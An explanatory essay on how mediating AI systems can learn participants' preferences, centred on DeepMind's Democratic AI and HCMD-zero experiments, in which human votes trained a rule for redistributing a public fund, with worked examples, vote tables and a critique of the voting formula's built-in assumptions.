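# How AI systems that mediate exchanges and allocations can learn what participants prefer

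## Allocating and mediating without an agreed measure of welfare

Many dealings between people now run through *mediating systems*, software that sets the terms on which people exchange, share or agree. A ride-hailing app fixes what the passenger pays and what the driver gets, a social network's ranking program determines whose posts reach whom, and a clearing house pairs donated kidneys with patients. Some of these systems follow rules that people wrote. Others learn their rules from data, so their builders must specify what the system should learn to do. The obvious goal, making everyone better off, is too vague to program, so researchers have proposed letting the participants supply the goal. They train the system to improve a measure based on how participants vote on, compare or rate the results, or on what participants do.

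A mediating system's *mechanism* is the rule that turns what participants do or report into an outcome for each of them. The study of such rules is called mechanism design, and auctions are its standard illustration. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to design mechanisms with neural networks, compares three ways of selling one item to two buyers who each make a sealed bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to Ana and £80 to Ben. If the price is fixed in advance at £60 and the higher bidder wins, both buyers will exaggerate wildly, because bidding more doesn't raise the price. If the winner pays her own bid, Ana will bid less than £100, and if she bids £75 she may lose the painting to Ben, who wants it less. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, Ana can bid £100, win, and pay £80. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price, so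 bidding lower risks losing a painting she would gladly have bought, and bidding higher risks winning it for more than it is worth to her. A rule like this, under which nobody can gain by misreporting a preference, is *strategy-proof*.

The auctioneer, though, has the unusually easy goal of giving the painting to whoever will pay most for it. (Even that goal is contestable, since Ben may long for the painting but have no money.) For taxes, kidneys or a news feed, the designer needs a *welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome by combining how well off each person is. The simplest one adds up everyone's welfare. Another counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. One research team trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy and scored the results by multiplying total income by a measure of equality. These formulas can rate the same outcome differently, and using any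 of them also requires *preference elicitation*, which means finding out what people want by asking them, having them vote, or watching what they choose. Friends picking a restaurant do this when they vote by a show of hands or remember who left half the curry last time.

### Why nobody can simply write the formula down

Designers often write down a measure of welfare even when none has been agreed. In *HCMD-zero*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) complain that designers often pick a mechanism's goal arbitrarily, without regard to what participants might prefer. There are several reasons to doubt that a more careful designer could settle the goal alone.

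People disagree widely about what is fair, even in very simple cases. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers had done a small online job, and one got a six-dollar bonus while the other got nothing. Each participant, who had no money at stake, could leave this alone, move some of the money to the other worker or split it evenly. Some participants learned that luck had decided who got the bonus, and others that the winner had done better work. A third group learned that luck had decided it, but that some of any money they moved would be lost. According to *A global geography of justice*, Il Sole 24 Ore's newspaper account of the working paper, about half of the participants worldwide were meritocrats, who accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Around 30 per cent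 were egalitarians, who want equal pay either way, and just under 20 per cent were libertarians, who accept the inequality whatever its source.

The worldwide shares hide differences between countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians mostly split the money when luck had decided the outcome, while Chinese participants far more often let the lucky worker keep everything. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study, reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. A welfare function that corrects for luck would therefore seem reasonable to most Norwegians but intrusive to many people in China and India. Participants all judged the same case of two workers and six dollars, so better information about it would not obviously bring them to agree.

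Even if everyone agreed to aim for the largest total well-being, the result could depend on how each person's well-being was scored. Suppose Cleo and Dan share a flat and can afford either a better sofa, which Cleo prefers, or faster internet, which Dan prefers. If each person's favourite scores 1 and the other option scores 0, the totals tie. If Dan's favourite scores 10 instead, the internet wins, even though his preferences haven't changed, because both scorings rank the internet above the sofa for him. Economists call such a score a utility. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes that any transformation that keeps the order of the scores gives an equally valid utility function, so which measures of social welfare a planner can use, if any, depends on how far utilities can be measured and compared between people.

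The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem limits what any method of combining rankings can achieve, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Amartya Sen, another economist, thought this too strict for a planner who is judging welfare and not just counting votes. He argued that such a planner may be justified in using comparable measurements of welfare as well as rankings. This leaves open where the measurements would come from.

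Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a partial answer. In their account, a common unit of utility exists when some transfer, defined without reference to anyone's tastes, raises each person's utility by the same amount wherever they start. If φₜ(x) is the situation x with t extra units of some good, the condition is u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t for every person's utility u. Money can serve as the unit only if an extra coin matters as much to someone who already has plenty as to someone who has almost none, which is a strong assumption. More than one unit may also qualify, and totals computed in different units will generally rank outcomes differently, so someone has to choose the unit on economic or moral grounds. In one of their examples, two tax reforms that raise equal revenue swap ranks when the planner switches from summing comparable utilities to summing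 a standard money measure of each household's welfare. Caradonna and Raines also say that their units need not match what anyone feels. Their condition is a test of when adding utilities is justifiable, and many real cases will fail it.

Watching what people choose is a risky way round these problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that people react to how an option is framed, cling to what they already have, anchor on irrelevant numbers and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. Choices can also be a poor guide to what is good for the chooser, as when someone scrolls through a feed until two in the morning. Learning people's biases along with their preferences, and then correcting for them, looks hard too. The paper cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues her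 preferences from one who acts against the opposite preferences, and that favouring simpler explanations does not solve this. A system therefore also needs some assumption about how people err that does not come from the data.

Asking people to spell out their preferences in full does not solve the problem either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that people cannot list their preferred choice for every situation a software agent might meet on their behalf, just as they cannot write a contract that covers every contingency.

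People also change their behavior in response to the allocation rule. If a company finds that too few of its drivers work on rainy evenings and raises pay when it rains, drivers will soon stay home until it rains. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) makes the general claim that when AI systems handle pricing and contracts, the data they learn from depend on the policy they follow, so learning from data cannot be separated from designing incentives. Even a good welfare function may mislead a designer who applies it to the way people behaved under the old rule.

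### A game with four players and three rules

A small game shows several of these difficulties quantitatively. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used it to test whether an AI system could design a rule that people prefer. Four players play ten rounds for real money. Each player starts every round with some coins, the *endowment*. One player, the *head player*, always gets 10 coins. The other three, the *tail players*, receive equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a public fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a mechanism divides all of it among the four players. A player's income for the round is the coins she kept plus her share of the fund.

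Koster and colleagues used three standard rules from political philosophy for dividing the fund. Under equal shares, which they call *strict egalitarian*, each player gets a quarter of the fund no matter what she put in. Under shares by amount, the *libertarian* rule, each player gets back 1.6 times her own contribution, as though she had invested it privately. Under shares by fraction, the *liberal egalitarian* rule, a player's share depends on the fraction of her endowment she gave, so a tail player who gives 4 coins out of 4 has the same claim as a head player who gives 10 out of 10. The idea is that players should answer for what they do and not for what they started with. If player i contributes cᵢ out of an endowment eᵢ, her share of the fund is cᵢ/eᵢ divided by the sum of that ratio over all four players.

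If four players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and all give everything, the fund collects 22 coins and grows to 35.2. Dividing it equally gives each player 8.8. Dividing it in proportion to the amount each player gave gives the head player 16 and each tail player 6.4. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player gave also gives everyone 8.8, because all four gave everything.

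Under equal shares, each coin a player puts in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, and she gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4. Each player therefore does better by keeping her coins and taking a share of what the others give. If everyone else gives everything, a head player who withholds her 10 coins ends up with 14.8, and a tail player who withholds her 4 ends up with 11.2. If everyone reasons this way, the fund stays empty and the players are left with their endowments. Shares by amount avoid this problem because each player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin she gives.

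Under shares by fraction, a head player does best by giving nothing when the tail players give everything. She keeps 10 coins that way, compared with about 8.9 if she gives 5 and 8.8 if she gives everything. The fund then holds the tail players' 12 coins, grows to 19.2 and pays them 6.4 each, and none of them can gain by giving less.

| Rule | Income if all give everything (head; each tail) | Income if each player looks after herself (head; each tail) | Total income in the second case |
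|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.8; 8.8 | 10; 4 | 22 |
| Shares by amount | 16; 6.4 | 16; 6.4 | 35.2 |
| Shares by fraction | 8.8; 8.8 | 10; 6.4 | 29.2 |

Shares by amount produce the highest total income, because it is the only one of the three rules under which selfish players still fill the fund. Shares by fraction are the most equal, with a gap of 3.6 coins between head and tail, compared with 9.6 under shares by amount. Equal shares leave a gap of 6, because the fund is empty and there is nothing to share. The three tail players are the majority, and their interest depends on what they expect the head player to give. If she gives nothing, shares by fraction and shares by amount both leave them with 6.4. If she gives anything, shares by fraction pay them more, up to 8.8, so they have a reason to vote for that rule and none to vote against it.

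The last two rows of the table show the disagreement about fairness. When the head player is selfish, moving from shares by fraction to shares by amount gives her 6 more coins and takes nothing from anyone. Somebody who cares only whether anyone loses will approve of the move, but somebody who minds the gap will not. Combining the two concerns in one formula doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result can depend on a technical choice that few players would ever notice. One such formula multiplies total income by one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that is 0 for perfect equality. Under this formula, shares by amount score 28.0 and shares by fraction score 26.5. If the coefficient is rescaled so that it can reach 1 in a group as small as four, which is a routine correction, both rules score 25.6.

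This arithmetic assumes that players understand the rule immediately and care only about their own coins. Real players have to learn how a rule works by playing. Even so, under shares by fraction, the head players' contributions did stay flat while the tail players' rose.

### What votes, comparisons, ratings and behaviour can tell a designer

If there is no agreed formula for welfare, the designer can instead train the mechanism on a signal from the participants, though each kind of signal requires its own assumptions.

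Koster and colleagues, and later Balaguer and colleagues, used votes to learn which rules players prefer. Players go through ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then vote for the one they want to play again. This way, nobody has to describe an ideal policy. As Balaguer and colleagues point out, it would be impractical to ask people how the fund should respond to every possible combination of endowments and contributions, but people can say which of two games they would rather repeat. The method assumes that ten rounds are enough to judge a rule, and that a good or bad experience came from the rule and not from the other players in the group.

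Majority rule also counts every vote the same, however much the voter has at stake. If everyone gives everything, moving from shares by amount to shares by fraction gives each tail player 2.4 more coins and takes 7.2 from the head player. The vote should go three to one in favour, even though the gains and the loss cancel in coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that majority rule maximises total utility when everyone has the same amount at stake. When the stakes differ, each vote has to be weighted by the voter's stake, and measuring stakes requires the common unit that is missing here.

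In a *pairwise comparison* a person sees two options and picks one, and from many such picks the designer infers a score for every option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of feedback as choices that reveal a hidden reward, gives the usual formula. If the options have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the person picks the first is

exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)),

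where β stands for how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she is tossing a coin. When β times the difference in reward is 1, she picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and when it is 3, about 95 per cent. People make mistakes, in other words, but the mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference grows. The systematic errors that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe do not fit this picture. There is a less visible problem too. Double all the rewards and halve β, and the formula predicts exactly the same choices, so a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly looks just like one who chooses carefully and hardly cares. A designer who pools the comparisons of many people with a single β has in effect decided that they are all equally careful.

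Developers of language models use comparisons of this kind in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the best one. The developers use many such judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would score any given answer, usually with the formula above. They then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because training produces far more answers than people could read. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the method assumes a single number can represent what people value, and that developers typically merge many people's judgements and overlook how far those people's values conflict. RLHF therefore contains a rule for combining people's preferences, even if the developers never deliberately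 chose one.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a rating as a score within a fixed range for a single item, such as the four stars out of five a passenger gives a driver. This makes ratings convenient when there is nothing to compare the item with. They can show how good something is, and not merely which of two things is better, but only if people use the scale in the same way. One passenger may give four stars for an excellent ride, while another takes off a star because the car smelled. Averaging their ratings assumes a common unit without establishing that there is one.

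Behaviour is the easiest signal to collect, because people produce it without being asked. It includes clicks, purchases and viewing time, as well as corrections and demonstrations, such as nudging a robot arm onto a better path or showing it the whole movement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that much work on recommender systems assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one she finds most rewarding. To infer a preference from behaviour, the designer must also know what alternatives the person thought she had and what she expected others to do. Balaguer and colleagues did not even assume that a player pursues the same goal when she contributes as when she votes, because she may want one thing for herself and another for the group. In the investment game, self-interested tail players put nothing into the fund under equal shares. An observer who took this for their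 preference would wrongly conclude that they have no use for a fund, when a full one would raise their income from 4 coins to 8.8.

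## The Democratic AI experiments, in which votes trained a redistribution rule

Koster and colleagues wanted a neural network to find a rule that people would vote for over each of the three standard rules of the investment game. Their method, Democratic AI, provided the first full demonstration that votes can guide the training of a mechanism. They used recorded games to train a rule, then held elections among new people playing for money.

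In a 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment, conclude that the rule carried over successfully from simulation to real players. They also say that such research is largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its products are not ready for the real world. Much of the support for both judgements comes from how the researchers turned a few thousand people's games into a form a network could train on.

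### From recorded games to a trained rule

Koster and colleagues trained the network on *virtual players*, neural networks that imitate how people play. It would have been simpler to try a rule on four people, let them vote, adjust the rule slightly and start again, but the network needed millions of games, and a single session with people took 20 to 30 minutes.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) first recorded people playing the game. Their preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, reports 4,809 ten-round games in the training data. These covered many endowments and redistribution rules, including early versions of the AI's own rule. In nearly half of the games, at least one person dropped out and a program that chose at random replaced them. The researchers did not train the virtual players to copy these random choices, but the people still in those games had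 been reacting to them.

After each round, a virtual player receives all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, and the fraction of their endowment each gave. It then outputs a probability for each possible contribution in the next round, from 0 to 10 coins. Training raises the probability of whatever the real person did next. Because the network keeps a memory of earlier rounds, it can learn habits such as giving less after others have given little. The researchers checked the virtual players against the games of 384 new people. Recorded human play is hard to replace with language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven language models matched people's first-round contributions to a public fund, but none still did by the final round.

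The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid her relative to her endowment, so the researchers built the votes from that. A virtual player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 (R_A − R_B))),

where R_A is what the fund paid her under rule A divided by her endowment, added up over the ten rounds. Suppose a tail player gets 4 coins a round, and rule A pays her 4 coins more than rule B over the whole game. The difference R_A − R_B is then 1, and she votes for A about 80 per cent of the time. It takes 10 extra coins to have the same effect on a head player.

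An election also needs a rival candidate. To find a strong one, Koster and colleagues defined a family of rules with two settings, v and w. The payout to player i is

yᵢ = v × (payout by fractions) + (1 − v) × (payout by coins),

and the payout by coins is 1.6 × [w cᵢ + (1 − w) c̄], where cᵢ is her own contribution and c̄ is the average of the other three. The payout by fractions has the same form, with fractions of endowment in place of coins and a scaling factor that makes the payouts add up to the fund. Setting w to 1 makes a player's payout depend only on what she gave herself. This yields shares by amount when v is 0 and shares by fraction when v is 1. Setting w to a quarter yields equal shares.

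The researchers then ran a tournament in which virtual players voted on pairs of these rules. Shares by fraction won narrowly, with 53.3 per cent of the votes against shares by amount and 50.6 per cent against a half-and-half mixture of the two. The researchers then trained the AI's rule to beat it.

The AI's rule is a neural network. In each round it receives each player's endowment, contribution and fraction contributed, and it outputs four shares that add up to one. It has no memory, so it can't punish a player for what they did in earlier rounds. It also ignores which seat a player occupies, so it can't adopt a policy such as never paying player 2.

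Each training step simulated 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under shares by fraction, paired them, and collected 2,048 virtual votes. The program then adjusted the network to win more votes. It repeated this 10,000 times, for a total of about ten million games. Part of the adjustment is direct, because a slightly larger share makes a player slightly more likely to vote for the rule. The rest accounts for how the rule affects what players contribute. Virtual players contribute whole coins, so their choices do not change smoothly with the rule. The program therefore adjusts the network to make the contributions seen in games where the rule won many votes more probable. This lets the network learn that giving the head player too little now will shrink the fund later.

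Finally, the researchers tested the rule on new people, added those games to their data and repeated the process. They named the result the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (*the learned rule* below).

### How people voted

A session with real players began with ten rounds under equal shares. The four players then tried the two rival rules, in an order that varied between groups, and voted. Nobody explained the rules to the players, who knew only that "referee A" would divide the fund in one game and "referee B" in the other, as Koster and colleagues describe on DeepMind's website. Their votes set the odds of which referee ran a last paid game, so they had a reason to vote sincerely.

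The screen showed what an equal split would have paid beside what the referee actually paid, which made equal shares look like the default and might have biased the vote. Koster and colleagues ran extra sessions in which players also experienced shares based on the amount each person contributed before they met the two referees. In the settings they checked, people still preferred the learned rule.

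The learned rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares (513 of 776), 60.8 per cent against shares by amount (450 of 740) and 54.5 per cent against shares by fraction (951 of 1,744). All three wins were statistically significant in tests that allowed for the fact that votes from the four players in a game are not independent.

Rich ("head") and poor ("tail") players voted differently, which the overall shares do not show. *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (Koster and Balaguer, 2023), a reprint of the journal article, reports their votes separately. In the four settings with unequal endowments, tail players preferred the learned rule to shares by amount in 339 of 441 votes, and head players did so in 32 of 147. Head players do well when contributions earn a fixed return, and most voted accordingly. The learned rule won because each group had three tail players and one head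 player, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majorities can override minorities in this way.

The learned rule's result against shares by fraction depended heavily on the endowments. The table gives the learned rule's share of the vote in each setting and the share the virtual players had predicted.

| Endowments | All players | Tail players | Head players | Virtual players' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
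| 10-2-2-2 | 46.0% | 40.9% | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 10-4-4-4 | 51.8% | 49.0% | 60.2% | 51.0% |
| 10-6-6-6 | 58.2% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| 10-8-8-8 | 51.7% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| 10-10-10-10 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 51.9% |

The learned rule lost the vote in the most unequal setting, 10-2-2-2, but probably by less than the preprint's figure suggests. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that it won 162 of 372 votes, or 43.5 per cent. The journal's chart shows 162 of 352, or 46.0 per cent, and only the smaller count fits the reported total of 1,744. The article's text still gives 47.4 per cent for the two most unequal settings combined, which matches the older count. The newer count would make it 48.8 per cent.

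The network's rule lost at 10-2-2-2 because tail players preferred shares by fraction by about three to two. Head players leaned towards the network's rule, although one might expect them to resent its penalty for small contributions. The researchers' simulations had suggested that shares by fraction was already the best available rule at these endowments, so a network trained to win votes had little room to improve on it.

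In the last row of the table, everyone has 10 coins, so shares by fraction and shares by amount are the same rule. Selfish players who understand that rule will give everything, which makes the total as large as it can be. Surprisingly, the learned rule still won 64.5 per cent of votes in one set of games and about 60 per cent in the other. Tacchetti and colleagues report that it overpaid generous players, and they suggest that this helped people discover sooner that giving pays. People who have only ten rounds to work out a rule may prefer one that is easier to learn.

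As the final column shows, the virtual players predicted a narrow win in every setting, with between 51.0 and 51.9 per cent of the vote, while the real results ranged from 46.0 to 64.5 per cent. They did correctly predict that shares by fraction would be the hardest rival to beat. Their predictions were accurate enough to train a winning rule, but not to replace the election.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty, which they call a paradox. Training a good rule requires good models of how people respond to it, but nobody can record responses to a rule that does not exist yet. The virtual players therefore had to extrapolate to rules unlike any in the recordings. Repeating the cycle with fresh data helps, because each round of testing exposes people to a rule closer to the final one. Imitation can still miss sudden shifts in group behaviour, such as the one the review describes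 in telephone adoption, which sped up greatly once enough people had one.

### Selfish simulations and human referees

Koster and colleagues trained a second network on programmed players that sought to maximise their own income. If people simply learned to earn as much as they could, such players would make it unnecessary to record people. These *rational players* had access to the exact rule, and after each round they shifted their contributions in whichever direction would earn them more if the others repeated their last contributions. When 736 people voted between the second network and the learned rule, the learned rule won 57.2 per cent of the votes.

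In unequal groups, the rule from the network trained on rational players paid most of the fund to the tail players and neglected the head player. Real head players quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Tail players outnumbered head players three to one and this rule was meant to favour them, but in the two most unequal settings they split almost evenly, with 106 votes for the learned rule and 113 for its rival. Head players gave the learned rule its majority by voting 50 to 23 for it. When endowments were equal, the two rules tied, which fits the idea that a model of people as selfish describes them well enough when nobody starts with an advantage.

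In this comparison, the rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, a formula the researchers had derived from human votes. Koster and colleagues allowed this to avoid handicapping the rational players unfairly. The experiment therefore shows the value of recording how people *contribute*, but not how a rule would fare if its designers had no human votes to learn from.

The researchers also tested the learned rule against human referees. They recruited 61 former players, trained them for 30 to 60 minutes and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The training included three full games with virtual players, after which each referee learned how many votes she had received. The referees then divided the fund for new groups with endowments of 10-4-4-4. The researchers made the network wait about as long as a person would before announcing its shares, so that its speed would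 not influence the vote. Players gave the learned rule about 63 per cent of their votes (138 of 219 in the journal's chart).

The human referees responded too weakly to what players did. They were reluctant to give the head player a very small payout, and they under-rewarded tail players who gave generously from the little they had. Unlike the network, they had the advantage of remembering earlier rounds, but they had practised on only three full games and a short refresher, compared with the network's ten million games. Koster and colleagues reply that the referees brought a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. Even so, referees with an hour of training are a modest standard, and the result is little evidence of how an experienced policymaker or a group free to negotiate its own rule would do.

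### What the network learned

Since the network has no memory, the researchers could chart its whole policy by feeding it every combination of contributions and recording the shares. The learned rule mostly resembles paying players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but a player who gives less than about half her endowment gets almost nothing back.

A simplified version shows what such a cut-off does. The head player starts with 10 coins and gives 4, while three tail players start with 4 coins each and give everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. If the fund is split in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player gave, the head player receives 3.0 coins and ends with 9.0, and each tail player receives 7.5. If the rule also pays nothing to anyone who gives less than half, the head player ends with only the 6 coins she kept. Each tail player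 then receives 8.5, because the network always pays out the whole fund and her share goes to the others.

In this simplified version, though, a selfish head player would still do best by giving nothing, just as she would under plain shares by fraction. A cut-off makes partial giving a bad choice, but it does not by itself make full giving the best one. The network's rule is smoother and also depends on how much the others give. Koster and colleagues conclude from charts of players' incomes that it gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete in contributing more. In the games people played, it balanced total income and equality better than its rivals did.

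Koster and colleagues interpret the harsh treatment of small contributions as evidence that people like rules that punish free riders, and they note that the policy does not belong to any one school of political philosophy. The votes support the second claim more firmly than the first, because people voted on whole games. A player who preferred the learned rule may have liked the larger fund, their own bigger payout, or seeing someone who contributed little get nothing. No experiment compared the learned rule with a version that lacked the penalty.

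### How much of the objective came from the votes

Koster and colleagues present Democratic AI as a way to spare researchers from choosing what a system should aim for. In a University of Exeter news release (2022), co-author Oliver Hauser said that the AI found its policies only by learning to maximise human votes. Strictly speaking, the votes it maximised came from a formula that contains assumptions about whose gains matter and how much.

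When two rules are nearly level, the probability that a virtual player votes for A is roughly ½ + 0.35 × (R_A − R_B), where R is the player's payout under each rule divided by her endowment. Across the four players, the network therefore gains votes in proportion to the sum of these ratios. This sum is a welfare function that favours the poor, since with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, a coin paid to a tail player counts five times as much as a coin paid to the head player. When the gap between the rules is wide, the curve flattens and extra coins for a player whose vote is nearly certain add little support, so the network gains more by paying players who are still undecided.

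The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. Suppose that under one rule a head player keeps all 10 of her coins each round and receives nothing from the fund, while under another she contributes all 10 and gets 8.8 back. She is 1.2 coins a round worse off under the second rule, but the formula makes her almost certain to vote for it because it counts only the coins she receives. Training therefore rewarded rules that drew coins into the fund, even from players who would have earned more by keeping them. This may be partly why the network came to penalise small contributions so heavily.

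So the learned rule's broadly egalitarian character partly reflects the researchers' design choices. The formula scored payouts relative to endowment, and the network learned to pay people for contributions relative to endowment. The researchers had also given the network each player's contribution as a precomputed fraction of endowment.

The method is still not circular. The researchers based the formula on what had influenced real voters in the pilots, not on a theory of justice, and they report that a wide range of other values for the 1.4 led to similar policies. They then put the trained rule to a vote among people who had never seen the formula. If the formula had badly misdescribed what people want, the trained rule should have lost more often than it did. The researchers chose the form of the objective, but they estimated it from votes and used further votes to check the result.

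### Why people voted as they did

The same data allow a check on the formula. Koster and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome when the others are held fixed. They tried to predict each person's vote from how the two rules differed in her payout relative to her endowment, her payout in coins, and the group's total contributions.

Payout relative to endowment was the only factor that reliably predicted votes against all four computer-run rivals. Total contributions never did. But payout in coins also predicted votes in the contests with shares by amount and shares by fraction, and in both it was the statistically clearer predictor. Each player has the same endowment under both rules, so her payout in coins and her relative payout rise and fall together, and the two measures differ only in how they compare one player with another.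 If both matter, an extra coin sways a tail player more than a head player, but by less than the formula assumed. At 10-2-2-2, for example, it would sway a tail player less than five times as much. The virtual players therefore probably overstated how easily a few coins could win over the poorest players, which may have contributed to the poor result in that setting.

In those two contests the learned rule also received more votes than payouts could account for, and a questionnaire offers some hints about why. After voting, each player said which referee would be better for them individually, for everyone and for the majority, and which was fairer, more lenient, more predictable and better at encouraging collaboration. Every answer except the one about leniency predicted the vote, and the answer about individual benefit was by far the strongest predictor. Koster and colleagues conclude that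 voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

There is decent evidence that people voted for rules that had paid them, but only suggestive evidence that they also voted for what they thought was right. Players answered the questions just after they had voted, when they may have wanted their choice to look principled, and people readily find a rule fair when it pays them well. The regression models also fitted worse when the researchers added a measure of inequality or the other players' payouts. Most of the signal in the votes was about the voter's own income, so votes like these are a limited guide to a population's sense of justice.

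### A research method, not a form of government

Koster and colleagues see Democratic AI as a way to devise policies that people might like, and they are emphatic that they do not propose government by AI. They rely on an old distinction between developing a policy and putting it into force, and would leave the second to elected representatives. In the preprint they add that people stay in control throughout. Researchers choose the rival rules, examine what the network has learned and measure its economic effects, and human policymakers decide whether any of it is safe, workable or fair. Jan Balaguer, one of the lead researchers, told Vice in *Google’s ‘Democratic AI’ Is Better at Redistributing Wealth Than America* that the work was fundamental research "explored in a toy domain".

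The researchers made that kind of scrutiny possible by giving the network no memory, which made it less powerful. With a memory, it might have won more votes, but its policy would have depended in complicated ways on who gave what and when. Without one, the whole policy fits on a two-dimensional chart that a person can study and put into words. Players also rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than the one trained on rational players. They rated it above equal shares too, which is odd because an equal split is about as simple as a rule can be.

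Human control over which rival rules the learned rule competes against is a less reassuring safeguard. It lets people set the terms of the contest, but the votes show only that a rule is more popular than the alternatives somebody thought to include. The voters never saw the learned rule written down and did not know that a machine had designed it. Koster and colleagues accept that people might have voted differently after reading a description, or might have preferred a human referee if they had known which one was human. In a real election, voters would expect to know what the rule was and who had designed it.

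The experiment drew its voters from crowdsourcing websites and combined their votes by simple majority. Tacchetti and colleagues write in their review that both choices need better justification when people disagree. They describe training on votes as "only a limited version of democracy", even with a better sample and voting rule, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The four players in the investment game could not communicate, so they could not propose a rule of their own, hear why the head player had stopped contributing, or bargain with her to start again.

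## Follow-up experiments on votes and on total returns

Democratic AI relied on a strong rival rule for the network to beat and a formula for how people vote, which the researchers had worked out from pilot games. A designer in a new setting might not have these, so Balaguer and colleagues designed HCMD-zero to start from a random rule and improve it using people's votes. Much the same team later trained a mechanism to maximise the money players took home, whether or not they would have voted for it.

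### Learning from votes without a rival rule

HCMD-zero keeps the investment game, with its head player, three tail players and growing fund, and repeats a cycle of four steps.

The first step is to *acquire* data. Groups of four people play two ten-round games, and each person votes for the game they would rather play again. Both games use the same rule and endowments, but no two games turn out alike. If a head player gives 8 coins a round in the first game and 3 in the second, for example, the tail players earn more in the first game and vote for it. From many such votes, the researchers can learn which patterns of giving and receiving people like, without needing a second rule.

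Balaguer and colleagues say players knew that the mechanism changed between games, but during training it did not change. They also stress that players had "skin in the game" because the winning mechanism would run a third paid game. That was true in the final test, but in training the third game would have had the same rule whichever way people voted.

Next, the researchers *model* the players by training virtual players on all the games so far. The part that predicts contributions works much as it did in Democratic AI, but the part that predicts votes is new, because the researchers no longer specify what voters care about. A ten-round game yields 120 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each round. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the game a score. It then uses the usual formula for pairwise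 comparisons to turn two games' scores into the probability of a vote for each. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the votes that people cast. The first iteration had only 292 votes to fit 120 weights, so the researchers also penalised large weights to keep a few odd games from distorting the model.

In the *optimise* step, the program adjusts the network to win more virtual votes against a copy of itself, which improves as the network does. The program makes 2,000 adjustments in each iteration except the last, when it makes 10,000. More adjustments per iteration would mean fewer rounds of data collection, but they would also take the network further from any rule people have played under, where the virtual players' predictions are least reliable.

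Finally, the researchers check for convergence by having every version of the network compete against every other in 100 simulated games. They stop training once the newest version no longer has a worthwhile lead. Later versions kept beating earlier ones until the seventh iteration, with no sign of a voting cycle in which an old version beats a new one. All the voters in this check were virtual, so it can't show that real people would have found no further improvements to vote for.

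Over the seven iterations, 1,656 people played in 414 groups, and the study cost about $40,000. Each group played three games, for a total of 1,242, about a quarter of the 4,809 used to develop the first vote-trained rule. This is a real reduction, although the researchers already knew at the start which kind of network suited this game.

The resulting rule is much like its predecessor. It pays players roughly according to the fraction of their endowment they give, with almost nothing for those who give little. This penalty grew harsher during training. With endowments of 10-8-8-8, a head player who gave nothing while the tail players gave 2 coins each got about 17 per cent of the fund after the fourth iteration, but only 6.1 per cent after the seventh.

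This resemblance suggests that Democratic AI's rule did not come mainly from the researchers' design choices. Democratic AI's voting formula divided payouts by endowment, which built in some favour towards the poor. HCMD-zero's voting model can't favour them this way, because a player's endowment is the same in both games and cancels out when their scores are compared. An extra coin in her payout counts the same whether she started with 2 coins or 10. Balaguer and colleagues also gave the network plain endowments and contributions, whereas its predecessor had received precomputed fractions. The evidence would be stronger if a different team had found the same thing in a different game.

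### A narrow win

In the final test, new players tried two rules, HCMD-zero and shares by fraction (the strongest of the three standard rules), and then voted between them. HCMD-zero won 54.3 per cent of the votes, with a p-value below 0.06.

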